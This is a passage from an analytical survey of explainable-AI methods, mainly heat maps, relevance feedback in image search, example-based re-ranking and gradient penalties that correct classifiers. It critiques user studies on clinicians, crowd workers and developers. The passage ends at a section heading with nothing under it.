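Recent studies with clinicians mostly fit this pattern. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies, 23 of them from 2025. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. The median study had only 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated just eight studies at low risk of bias.

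The review also counts positive effects on decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but this figure mixes the effect of the AI's answer with the effect of the explanation. One of the 23 tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained. The 0.8 points gained with the map were not statistically significant, and practice could also have contributed to them because the surgeons used the map last.

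*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much larger effect. With Grad-CAM, its three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 scans, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they read each scan without the map first, so they may have been faster and more accurate partly because they had already seen the scan.

A better design compares the same AI with and without its explanation. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* does this for genetic syndromes by showing one group the AI's predictions and another group the predictions with saliency maps. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* also makes this comparison, for diabetic eye disease, using boxes around the evidence as the explanation. However, that study had only six readers, three of whom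 were co-authors.

Only one of the low-risk studies in the review used AI during real-time care. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. In another low-risk study, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the explanations harder to understand, left trust unchanged and reduced diagnostic accuracy.

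Over-reliance remains a concern, but only six studies in the review directly measured whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Two found that they did, using explanations designed for that purpose, such as arguments for competing diagnoses. Two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI on 86% of the cases it had deliberately been set up to get wrong, although the explanations included decision rules, not just heat maps.

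### Finding a model's errors

The best evidence that heat maps help comes from studies in which people look for faults in a model. In the husky and wolf experiment, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points compared with no map, and people applied what they had learned to new photographs. Müller likewise found the most consistent benefits in studies of bug and bias detection. In two of those studies, maps made participants less likely to recommend a biased model for sale and more likely to recommend a normal one, though participants didn't reject the biased model completely.

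In the interviews that Müller reviews, professional developers also described using heat maps to spot unreasonable attention, form a hypothesis about which features a model uses, and test it. Heat maps suit this work better than they suit checking one diagnosis at a time, because a developer can compare maps from many images.

Heat maps work best for finding errors tied to a particular part of the image. They helped people recognise models that relied on misleading features of the training images, but not models that were trained on wrong labels, had partly random weights or were given unfamiliar input. In one study, participants judging whether a model relied on an artefact in its data did better than chance with Grad-CAM but not with Integrated Gradients.

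Developers can also stop too soon. Some found an apparent problem in a few examples but didn't check more of the dataset, so they couldn't tell whether it affected a handful of images or thousands.

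## Re-ranking search results with heat maps and user feedback

In image search, a user who sees from a heat map that the system has matched the wrong part of a photograph can mark the result accordingly, and the system can use that feedback to re-order the other results. Kitware, an American software company, built a search system that works this way, tested it on crowd workers, and reported results in 2019 and 2021. In the first test, heat maps helped with half of the queries and hurt with the other half. In the second, users with heat maps found slightly more images of some kinds of object but took much longer.

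### From marks to a new order

Relevance feedback began in text search. The classic method, which Rocchio published in 1971, keeps ranking items by their closeness to the query but moves the query itself. In image search, $q$ is the query's embedding, $\bar r$ is the average embedding of the results that the user marked relevant, and $\bar n$ is the average for those marked not relevant:

$$q' = \alpha q + \beta \bar r - \gamma \bar n$$

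The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed in advance. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for dog and one for car mirror. A user who wants dogs searches with a photograph whose embedding is (2, 4), so the mirror counts for more than the dog. The user marks a dog photograph at (3, 1) relevant and a mirror photograph at (0, 4) not relevant. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \gamma = ½$, the new query is $(2 + 1.5 - 0,\ 4 + 0.5 - 2) = (3.5, 2.5)$, and the dog now counts for more than the mirror.

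According to *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026), researchers applied this idea to images using weighted features and probabilistic models, then support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM learns a boundary between two groups of examples and places it as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The boundary can be curved, so it can capture preferences that moving a single query point can't. The old methods still interest researchers. *A comparative demonstration of relevance feedback methods for image retrieval* (Scotti, Vadicamo and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform on which users can compare Rocchio's method, an SVM method and two others under the same conditions.

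Kitware's system trains a classifier on the user's marks:

1. Before any search, a program computes an embedding for every image in the archive and stores it in an index.
2. The user supplies a query image. The system computes its embedding and shows the archive images with the nearest embeddings.
3. The user marks results as relevant or not relevant. In one version of the system, each result comes with a heat map.
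4. The system trains a small classifier on the embeddings of the marked images. Dong and colleagues used an SVM.
5. The classifier scores the results and puts the highest scores first. The user can then mark more images and repeat the last two steps.

The large network that computes the embeddings stays the same throughout, so a few dozen marks are enough to train the classifier.

The user marks whole images, not maps. *WhittleSearch* (2015) notes that the system never learns from such marks in what way an image is relevant. A user who marks a photograph of a dog in a car may have meant the dog, the car or the street. The heat map doesn't fix this, because it passes information only from the system to the user, so it can affect the new order only by changing which images the user marks, or how. Vasu and colleagues suggest, for example, that a user might withhold a "relevant" mark when the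 map fails to highlight the right object, which would give the classifier better examples to learn from.

Other systems let users give feedback on parts of an image. *Relevance feedback based saliency adaptation in CBIR* (Nguyen and Worring, 2005) describes one that divides each image into regions. In the paper's example, the starting region covered almost the whole photograph, including both red flowers and green leaves, so the search returned images with a similar mix of colours. After the user clicked on the red part, the system adjusted its settings for dividing images, applied them to the whole collection, and returned images with red regions on various backgrounds.

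Searching by regions with adjusted settings generally beat searching by features of the whole image in a test on 1,100 photographs. No users took part. The program tried every region of each query image and kept the one with the best results, so the test measured what an ideal user could have achieved.

### A heat map of similarity

Kitware's similarity-based saliency map, SBSM, slides a block over a search result and measures how much farther the result moves from the query. Let $Q$ be the query image, $A$ the result, $f$ the network that computes embeddings and $d$ a distance between embeddings. The mask $m$ is 0 inside the block and 1 everywhere else, so $A \odot m$ is the result with the block covered. One position of the block gives

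$$K(Q, A, m) = \max(D' - D,\ 0)\,(1 - m), \qquad D = d\big(f(Q), f(A)\big), \quad D' = d\big(f(Q), f(A \odot m)\big)$$

The factor $1 - m$ assigns the increase in distance to the pixels under the block and gives every other pixel 0. Each pixel's final value is the average over all the blocks that covered it:

$$\text{SBSM}(Q, A) = \frac{\sum_i K(Q, A, m_i)}{\sum_i (1 - m_i)}$$

We can see what this measures by adding a third number, for background, to the toy embedding. The query is now (2, 4, 0) and the result is (2, 3, 1). If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the two images are $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$ apart. We assume that each part of the result fits exactly under one block, and that covering a part sets its number to 0.

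| Part of the result covered | Embedding | Distance to query | Change | SBSM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 3, 1) | 2 | – | – |
| Dog | (0, 3, 1) | 4 | +2 | 2 |
| Mirror | (2, 0, 1) | 5 | +3 | 3 |
| Background | (2, 3, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

When a car mirror is the brightest part of a heat map, someone looking for dogs can see that the system has matched mainly on the wrong object. Dong and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar case, in which the query and both results contain a dog and a car mirror. Without a map, the user couldn't tell which object the system had matched on.

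Covering the background would bring the result closer to the query, but the formula discards decreases in distance, so the background gets 0 and looks the same on the map as a part with no influence. Grad-CAM loses negative evidence in the same way when it clips its values.

Dong and colleagues used a block 20 pixels wide and moved it 4 pixels at a time. If the image is 224 pixels wide, the block has $(224 - 20)/4 + 1 = 52$ positions in each direction, so one map takes $52^2 = 2{,}704$ runs of the network, and a page of 20 results takes 54,080. The block covers a pixel in the middle of the image in 25 of its positions, but a corner pixel in only one.

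The embeddings of the covered images don't depend on the query, so a program could compute them in advance. For an archive of 123,000 images, that means storing about 333 million embeddings, which would fill about 2.7 terabytes at 2,048 four-byte numbers each. Computing maps only for the results on screen saves the storage but may keep the user waiting.

### After the classifier takes over

SBSM explains a result's distance to the query, which determines the initial ranking. After the first round of user feedback, the classifier determines the ranking instead, but the SBSM formula doesn't include the classifier.

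In the toy example, suppose the user's marks have trained a classifier whose score is twice the dog number minus the mirror number. The result at (2, 3, 1) scores $4 - 3 = 1$. Covering the dog lowers the score to −3, and covering the mirror raises it to 4. So the dog moves the result up in the new order, and the mirror moves it down. But the result's SBSM is the same as before, because neither the query nor the result has changed, and the mirror is still the brightest part. A user who checked the map to see whether the system had learned to rank images with dogs higher would wrongly conclude that it hadn't.

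The map still correctly shows which parts make the result resemble the query photograph. To explain the new order, a program could keep the sliding block and measure the drop in the classifier's score instead of the rise in distance. In the example, the dog would get 4 and the mirror 0. This would need no extra runs of the network, because both maps could use the same covered images and embeddings.

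The problem also affects how to interpret both user studies. Users gave feedback over several rounds, so a map that was accurate for the first page of results could be out of date by the next. If the maps had little effect, it might be because people can't use heat maps or because these maps described a ranking that no longer applied.

### Twelve queries, six better and six worse

Dong and colleagues ran their test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They picked 12 query photographs at random from the MS-COCO collection. Each contained two classes of object, one of which was the target. Three workers searched for each target with maps and three others without. All the workers had to mark each of the top 20 results as relevant or not relevant in each of two rounds. Dong and colleagues then measured the share of the final top 50 images that contained the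 target.

Feedback improved the results for every query, with or without maps. For broccoli, 18 of the top 50 images in the first search contained broccoli. After feedback, the count rose to 22 without maps and 26 with them. Across all 12 queries, maps led to better results for six and worse results for six, as expected if they made no difference. But with three workers per condition, the test could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

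Dong and colleagues believe the six failures occurred because the maps in these searches often missed the target and highlighted another object or the background. A worker who saw such a map had to mark the image as relevant or not, and probably chose "not relevant" even though the target was in the picture. Workers without maps marked the image relevant if they saw the target.

Rocchio's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a misleading heat map can harm re-ranking. Suppose the query is (2, 4), where the first number is for dog and the second for mirror, and the result is (2, 3), an image that contains a dog but has its mirror highlighted. With the same weights as before, marking the result "relevant" moves the query to (3, 5.5) and raises the ratio of dog to mirror from 0.50 to 0.55. Marking it "not relevant" moves the query to (1, 2.5) and lowers the ratio to 0.40, because a user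 who tries to reject the mirror also rejects the dog. The better mark in this case is "relevant", since the result has more dog relative to mirror than the query does, but a user who looks only at the brightest region can't know this.

The explanation is plausible, but Dong and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and they don't report how many marks were wrong. They could have tested it by comparing the workers' marks with MS-COCO's labels, which list the objects in each image.

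After each round, workers rated how confident they were that the system had matched the right object. For 11 of the 12 queries, the version with the higher rating also had the better search results. Dong and colleagues put more weight on this result and take it as evidence that the maps connect the user's view of an image with the features the system uses. A simpler explanation is that workers who see more broccoli on the screen may well feel more confident that the system is matching broccoli, with or without a map.

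### 476 workers and 24 kinds of object

In the much larger 2021 study, Vasu and colleagues recruited 476 workers from the same website. Each worker did one search with maps and one without, in random order and for different kinds of object. The archive held about 123,000 MS-COCO images, and the 160 query photographs covered 24 classes, such as forks, ovens and umbrellas. Workers had to find at least 12 further images of the named object, and the main measure was how many images of that object the system had retrieved by the end. Unlike the workers in 2019, they didn't have to mark every result, so they could skip an image if its map confused them.

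Vasu and colleagues split the classes in half twice, once by clutter (how many other classes usually appear in the same image) and once by object size. Their main results are for the 12 more cluttered classes and the 12 with smaller objects. The table gives averages per search, and the changes in marks and in finds per minute are calculated from those averages.

| | Without maps | With maps | Change |
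|---|---|---|---|
| Images found, cluttered classes | 17.7 | 18.9 | +6.5% |
| Images found, small objects | 17.9 | 18.6 | +3.9% |
| Marks given, cluttered classes | 37.9 | 39.6 | +4.5% |
| Marks given, small objects | 31.2 | 32.9 | +5.4% |
| Seconds taken, cluttered classes | 440.9 | 589.1 | +33.6% |
| Seconds taken, small objects | 491.2 | 625.7 | +27.3% |
| Finds per minute, cluttered classes | 2.4 | 1.9 | −20% |
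| Finds per minute, small objects | 2.2 | 1.8 | −18% |

The 6.5% is a gain of 1.2 images per search, though the paper's abstract calls it a gain in accuracy. Workers with maps spent an extra 148 seconds per search, or about two minutes for each additional image. Workers without maps found an image every 25 seconds, so at that rate they would have found about six more in another 148 seconds. Their rate would probably have dropped as the easy images ran out, but they might well have matched the group with maps. The study didn't give the two groups equal time, so it doesn't show that maps make a search more efficient. Maps could still be worth the extra time if missing an image has serious consequences, as in a search for evidence.

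Vasu and colleagues report that marks increased by 5.5% for cluttered classes and 4.4% for small objects, but their averages imply roughly the opposite. Either the two percentages or the two pairs of averages are probably swapped. The discrepancy matters little because the increase is about 5% in both groups.

#### How strong is the evidence for a gain?

To test whether the gain could be due to chance, Vasu and colleagues shuffled the labels "with maps" and "without maps" 10,000 times and recalculated the gain each time. For cluttered classes, about 9% of the shuffles produced a gain at least as large as the real one (p = 0.09). They count this result as significant because they had set their threshold at 0.1, but it wouldn't be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. For small objects, the p-value was 0.18, which is above both thresholds.

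Testing more than one group also increases the risk of a false positive. With a threshold of 0.1 and two independent tests, the chance that at least one looks significant when there is no real effect is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$. The two groups here share six classes, so the tests aren't independent and the true figure is somewhat lower.

Vasu and colleagues chose the 24 classes after a pilot study suggested that maps helped more with images containing many kinds of object. The idea about clutter therefore came before the main experiment and wasn't simply a pattern they noticed in its results, assuming that the 476 searches don't include the pilot's. But choosing the classes this way also means that they don't represent image search in general, and that a gain averaged over them would probably be too optimistic. The paper introduces the exact division into two halves only after presenting the results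 class by class. Splitting at the middle is a natural choice, but a reader can't tell whether Vasu and colleagues also tried other splits.

Dividing the classes by both clutter and size shows where the gain came from:

| Classes | Examples | Images found | Marks given | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered, small | fork, book | +9% | −9% | +22% |
| Cluttered, large | oven, sink | +1% | +27% | +48% |
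| Uncluttered, small | apple, clock | −1% | +16% | +30% |
| Uncluttered, large | cake, laptop | 0% | +5% | +33% |

Nearly all of the gain came from six classes: books, chairs, forks, knives, spoons and wine glasses. For these, workers with maps found more images with fewer marks, as one would expect if maps led to better marks. For large objects in cluttered scenes, workers with maps gave 27% more marks and took 48% longer but found almost no extra images. These figures come from smaller groups of 89 to 150 searches, and the paper gives no p-values for them, so the pattern may not replicate.

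The gain for small objects in cluttered scenes, if real, may have little to do with understanding the system. A fork on a crowded table is easy to overlook, and a bright patch could simply help the worker spot it. Vasu and colleagues say that the maps help by highlighting the object of interest. A box from an ordinary object detector might do the same job faster. To separate better understanding from easier spotting, the study would have needed a third group with a highlight that didn't come from the search system. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen included such a control in their study of classifiers, and the control did about as well as Grad-CAM on everyday photographs.

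#### What the workers thought of the maps

On a six-point scale, 83% of workers agreed at least slightly that a map helped them understand how the system "thinks", 62% that maps made the system easier to use, and 60% that maps helped them give better feedback. But when Vasu and colleagues asked about preferences, 58% agreed that they would rather do the task with maps, and 60% that they would rather do it without. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% must have agreed with both. The most likely reason is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, in which case the other favourable percentages are also too high.

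The preference for maps wasn't clearly stronger for cluttered images, where maps seemed to help most. The 83% figure measures whether workers felt they understood the system. Nobody asked them to predict what it would return next, which would have tested their understanding.

### Similarity maps on medical images

A doctor might search an archive for earlier scans that resemble a patient's. In *X-MIR* (2022), Hu, Vasu and Hoogs compared three kinds of similarity map for such searches, using chest X-rays (normal, pneumonia or COVID-19) and photographs of skin lesions (melanoma and two harmless conditions). For each collection, they trained a network to place images of the same class close together. The top result had the same class as the query about 90% of the time for the X-rays and about two-thirds of the time for the skin lesions.

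One of the three maps was SBSM, which moves a block 24 pixels wide by 5 pixels at a time and takes 1,681 runs on a 224-pixel image. Another used gradients. The third, activation mapping, compares the cells of the last feature maps directly and needs only one run per image. For each cell of the result, it averages the similarity to every cell of the query.

Activation mapping is the counterpart of the class activation map. Suppose similarity is the dot product of two embeddings, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up. Let $b_j$ be the list of feature values in cell $j$ of the result, and let $Z$ be the number of cells. The result's embedding $f(A)$ is the average of the $b_j$, so

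$$f(Q) \cdot f(A) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_j f(Q) \cdot b_j$$

The terms $f(Q) \cdot b_j$ form the map, and their average is the similarity. Hu and colleagues use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings. Applying the same division to every cell rescales the map without changing its pattern. The formula could also be used to explain the order after feedback with little computation. If the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's values, its weights can replace $f(Q)$, and the map then shows how much each cell raises or lowers the score. This wouldn't work directly with Dong and colleagues' SVM, because its boundaries are curved.

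Hu and colleagues compared the maps using deletion and insertion tests, which they adapted to track similarity to the query instead of a class probability. They used maps from networks with random weights as a control.

| | X-rays: insertion | X-rays: deletion | Skin: insertion | Skin: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSM | 83.2 | 64.8 | 75.8 | 58.2 |
| Gradient-based map | 85.4 | 67.6 | 75.1 | 56.8 |
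| Activation mapping | 85.5 | 67.5 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| SBSM, random weights | 78.0 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 60.3 |
| Gradient-based map, random weights | 79.2 | 74.6 | 72.1 | 61.4 |
| Activation mapping, random weights | 79.1 | 74.5 | 72.1 | 61.1 |

High insertion and low deletion scores are better. SBSM did best on deletion for X-rays and on insertion for skin lesions, but worst on the other two measures, so no method was best overall. The other two methods produced almost identical maps. All three beat their controls, though SBSM's deletion score on skin lesions was only 2.1 points better than that of a network that had learned nothing. Activation mapping does about as well as SBSM and needs only a single run, so it seems the better choice for a system that has to show maps while someone waits, provided that a 7 by 7 grid is fine enough.

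The example maps look like a poor guide to which results a doctor should trust. On X-rays, maps for correct results tended to highlight the lungs, while maps for incorrect results more often highlighted the shoulder blades or the heart, but Hu and colleagues saw many exceptions to both patterns. On skin images, the map seemed always to highlight the lesion, whether or not the result had the right diagnosis. It would therefore not help a doctor identify the one-third of top results that were wrong, and a user giving feedback based on the map would have no reason to mark them down. Hu and colleagues did not test the maps with doctors, though they say they would like to.

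The maps may be more useful to developers. Hu and colleagues also mapped each image's similarity to itself, which shows what its embedding depends on without involving a query. They averaged these maps over each class and subtracted one average from another. The difference between COVID-19 and normal X-rays was concentrated near the edges of the picture, apparently because the COVID-19 images were more zoomed in on average. A network could exploit that difference without learning anything about the disease. The maps don't prove that this network did, but a developer could check by cropping all the X-rays the same way.

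### Feedback with image-and-text models

Many newer search systems use models such as CLIP, which place images and text in the same embedding space, so a user can search for pictures by describing them. Relevance feedback also works with these models. *Revisiting Relevance Feedback for CLIP-based Interactive Image Retrieval* (2024) uses the same basic loop as Kitware, in which the user provides a query image, marks results yes or no, and gets an updated ranking, but it computes the embeddings with CLIP.

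In *VisualReF*, a prototype from 2025, the user enters a text query and marks the retrieved images as relevant or irrelevant. A captioning model, which describes images in words, uses these marks to help improve the search.

*A Little More Like This* (Khaertdinov, Popa and Tintarev, 2025) measured how much such feedback can help, using four models of different sizes. Each query was a caption that matched a single image in the collection. The score was 1 if that image came first, ½ if it came second, and so on, with 0 if it wasn't in the top five. Feedback raised the average score by 3% to 5% for smaller models and by 1% to 3% for larger ones. The researchers simulated users' marks with captions that people had written for the images, and they treat the results as an upper limit on what feedback could achieve.

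They also tried doing without the user by assuming that the top five results are relevant. Their version of Rocchio's formula gives each result $z_i$ a weight $w_i$, which is higher the closer the result is to the query. The weights add up to 1. The formula then uses $w_i$ to add each result to the query and $1 - w_i$ to subtract it:

$$q' = 0.8\,q + 0.1 \sum_i w_i z_i - 0.1 \sum_i (1 - w_i)\, z_i = 0.8\,q + 0.1 \sum_i (2 w_i - 1)\, z_i$$

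A result pulls the query towards itself only if its weight is more than ½, which at most one result can have. If the five similarities are 0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.26, the largest weight is about 0.29, so the formula subtracts all five results from the query, which is nearly the opposite of treating them as relevant. Khaertdinov and colleagues report that the method has shortcomings when it uses the images themselves. It does better with automatic captions of those images, even though the formula is the same, so the formula can't be the only problem.

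Their most elaborate method is a small transformer that takes in the query, patches of the top images and words from their captions, and produces a single embedding to add to the query. Its attention weights can be drawn as a heat map over the patches. Unlike an SBSM map, this one comes from the computation that changes the ranking. But a large attention weight on a patch doesn't show whether the patch moved a particular image up or down.

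*InfoCIR* (2026) combines heat maps with feedback in a search that takes an image and a text prompt, such as a photograph of a green apple and the words "a red apple". The user picks a result close to what they want. A language model then suggests new prompts, and the system shows how each one would change the ranking. A gradient-based heat map marks the image regions that contribute to the match, and a bar chart shows the contribution of the words in the prompt.

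Eight master's students tried to find a cartoon-like picture of an animal, starting from a realistic photograph. They had five minutes to get it into the top three results. Three of the eight succeeded with a plain search page, and seven succeeded with the full system. Counting each failure as 300 seconds, the average time was 277 seconds with the plain page and 133 seconds with the full system. The average number of queries was 7.4 with the plain page and 3.3 with the full system.

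This is a large improvement, but some of it may be due to practice. The two groups did the tasks in opposite orders, but everyone used the plain page before the full system. The full system added the suggested prompts, the heat map and several charts at once, so the experiment can't show what the map contributed.

The students' comments suggest that the heat map didn't help much. Five of the eight chose the suggested prompts as the most helpful feature. They used the heat map mainly to check that the system had matched the right object, and several found it too slow to be useful during the task. One said it clarified what the model was attending to but didn't help with changing the prompt. Users can't act on the map directly, because the language model never receives it. *InfoCIR* proposes letting users sketch regions or draw masks to guide the next prompt, so that someone who saw the wrong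 part of an image highlighted could correct it on the image itself.

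## Re-ranking classes and correcting the model's evidence

A heat map can show that a classifier relied on the wrong part of a photograph, but it leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Some systems change the answer by changing the evidence behind it. PCNN, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, re-ranks classes using example images, without heat maps or user feedback. Other systems let a person choose which regions a classifier compares, or mark regions it should learn to ignore.

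### Comparing the photograph with examples

PCNN, short for "probable-class nearest neighbours", leaves the original classifier as it is. It re-orders the ten most probable classes by multiplying each class's probability by a score $s$. The score comes from a second network, the comparator, which judges whether the photograph $x$ and the most similar training image $n_c$ from class $c$ show the same class:

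$$R_c = P_c(x) \times s(x, n_c)$$

Suppose a classifier has to name a tern, a kind of seabird, and finds three species probable:

| Class | Classifier's probability | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspian tern | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| Elegant tern | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Royal tern | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The elegant tern moves from second place to first. The royal tern has the highest comparator score but stays third because the classifier gave it a low probability.

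Nguyen and colleagues trained the comparator on pairs of similar-looking images. Some pairs came from the same class, and others matched an image with its nearest neighbour from a class that the classifier could easily confuse with the right one. Using these difficult pairs, rather than picking wrong classes at random, raised accuracy on birds from 86.55% to 88.59%. Training the comparator at all mattered far more than how the wrong classes were chosen. When they re-ranked the classes by the similarity of the classifier's own embeddings instead, accuracy was 60.20%, below the classifier's original 85.83%.

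The table gives the accuracy of four ResNet-50 classifiers. Two of them classify birds. One of these was first trained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and the other on ImageNet.

| Photographs | Classifier alone | Re-ranked by comparator alone | Re-ranked by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (iNaturalist) | 85.83% | 87.72% | 88.59% |
| Birds (ImageNet) | 62.98% | 71.63% | 74.46% |
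| Cars | 89.73% | 89.90% | 91.06% |
| Dogs | 85.82% | 83.39% | 86.31% |

The product beat the original classifier in every case, including with two smaller ResNets. For dogs, the gain was only half a point, and using the comparator alone made the ranking worse. Weak classifiers gained the most. A comparator built from the iNaturalist network raised the accuracy of three ImageNet-trained bird classifiers by about 20 points, but much of that gain probably comes from the comparator's better training on wildlife rather than from re-ranking.

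Re-ranking can't help if the correct class isn't among the ten candidates, though for birds it is 98.63% of the time. It also makes classification about seven times slower. A user can see which example images changed the order, but the comparator is itself a neural network, and its score doesn't show which features it matched between the two birds.

#### Showing the examples to people

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the example images help people judge a label. Sixty lay users each saw 30 bird photographs with the system's top label for each, and accepted or rejected the label. About half of the labels were wrong. One group saw five training images of the predicted species, and the other saw one image from each of the five most probable species.

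| | Five images of one species | One image each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Seeing similar species made users more suspicious, so they rejected more of the wrong labels but also more of the right ones. The overall gain of ten points therefore depends on how often the classifier is wrong. On ordinary test photographs, it is right 88.59% of the time. If users accepted and rejected labels at the same rates on those photographs, they would be right about 76% of the time when shown five species and about 83% when shown one. Accepting every label would be more accurate than either. Under the same assumption, showing five species is better than showing one only when the classifier is right less than about 71% of the time. These figures are rough, because users might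 become more trusting if they met fewer errors.

### Choosing the patches a classifier compares

Users can also directly choose which parts of an image a classifier uses as evidence. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) describes CHM-Corr++, which lets them do this for photographs of birds. It builds on CHM-Corr, a classifier that finds the 50 training images most similar to a photograph, divides the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and compares patches with their counterparts in those images. In CHM-Corr++, the user selects patches on the grid, and the classifier answers again using only those.

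In the paper's example, the model compares patches of a red bird's body and misclassifies it as a summer tanager. When the user adds the patches that contain the beak, the model correctly changes its answer to "cardinal". The correction applies only to that photograph, because selecting patches doesn't retrain the model.

Eighteen people with machine-learning expertise, mostly graduate students, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept or reject the classifier's original label. The classifier had mislabeled half of the 600 photographs in the pool. Both versions showed five training images with matching patches marked. Users of the interactive version tried about two new selections per photograph.

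| | Fixed explanation | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Original label correct | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Original label wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The difference of 0.9 points wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy varied by more than ten points between users, so the study could have missed a gain of a few points, but it found no sign of a large one. Interaction didn't make people better at rejecting wrong labels.

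People's accuracy depended on whether the classifier's label changed when they changed the patches. When the classifier kept a wrong label, they rejected it only 52.55% of the time. When it switched from a wrong label to the correct species, they rejected the original label 65.43% of the time, so about a third of the time they still accepted the wrong label after seeing the right one. They couldn't know which of the two answers to believe. Some were also misled when a correct label changed to a wrong one. Their accuracy was 75.21% in those cases, compared with 90.80% when the correct label stayed the same.

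Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The birds were mostly large and centred, so the classifier was usually using a sensible part of the image already, and for many photographs it couldn't identify the species. Both reasons seem likely, and cluttered scenes would be a fairer test of the idea. A more basic limitation is that users judged only the original label, so their scores don't show whether choosing patches gave them better answers.

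### Penalising a network for using marked regions

A correction that should outlast a single photograph has to change the network's weights. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed doing this with the gradient. A person marks the pixels that should not matter, for example a photographer's tag, and training penalises the network for having large gradients there. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if pixel value $d$ of image $n$ is marked as irrelevant and 0 if it isn't, and let $P_{nk}$ be the probability of class $k$ for image $n$, whose correct class is $y_n$. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

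$$-\sum_n \log P_{n y_n} \;+\; \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log P_{nk} \right)^2$$

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second part grows when a small change to a marked pixel would change the probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Images without marks add nothing to the second part, so a person doesn't have to mark the whole collection.

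Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the network's test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as on digits without squares.

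#### A loop with a user

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) used the penalty in a training loop with user feedback. The program picks an image and shows the user the predicted label and an explanation. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation marks something irrelevant, the user marks the mistake. The program then retrains the network. For convolutional networks, they applied the penalty to the gradients at the last feature maps, which Grad-CAM uses, instead of the gradients at the pixels.

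The loop can also work without gradients. The program makes copies of the image, randomises the irrelevant part of each, keeps the label the same, and adds these counterexamples to the training set. On small pictures of clothes with misleading pixels, test accuracy was 48% without correction, 85% with the penalty, and 82% to 85% with counterexamples. These figures are for a simulated user that always gave correct and complete feedback.

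Schramowski and colleagues also retrained a classifier that recognised horses by the photographer's tag, the shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had found. The new heat maps no longer marked the tag, and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. A drop is expected if the test photographs also contain the tag, because the shortcut would have worked on them. But the clean maps are weak evidence that the network stopped using the tag, since the training had penalised the gradients that would mark it.

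Their experiment with sugar beet is more convincing because it tested the network's behaviour. The network classified leaf samples as healthy or diseased from hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than red, green and blue. It was right 99% of the time, but its maps marked the jelly under the leaves. After training with the penalty, its accuracy was 95%. The researchers then replaced the background in new test images with a uniform average. With the average of the whole training images, the original network's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected network's was 82%. With the average of the background only, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%.

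#### Meeting the penalty without learning the right feature

The penalty discourages the network from using one kind of evidence, but it doesn't specify what to use instead. Ross and colleagues showed this with tiny pictures that could be classified by either of two rules: whether the four corners had the same colour, or whether three pixels in the top row had different colours. Networks normally learned the corner rule, but switched to the other when the corners were marked as irrelevant. Both rules were legitimate there, but in real photographs the next-easiest rule may be another shortcut. If every horse photograph has a tag and a fence, and someone marks only the tag, the network can use the fence.

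A network can even keep using the marked region despite the penalty, because the penalty measures only the effect of tiny changes. As in the earlier fur example, a score can level off once there is plenty of evidence. If the "horse" score has levelled off with the tag in view, the gradient and the penalty are both zero, yet removing the tag could still take the score from 1 to 0. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from the boundary between two classes. When the penalty is applied to the last feature maps, information about the tag can also reach unmarked cells, because each cell depends partly on pixels outside its own square.

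*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes later methods that limit how much the output can change when the irrelevant part is altered, instead of relying on the gradient at a single point. These methods fit the goal better, but with the tag they would help only if they tried changes large enough to move the score off its plateau.

### Better maps without better behaviour

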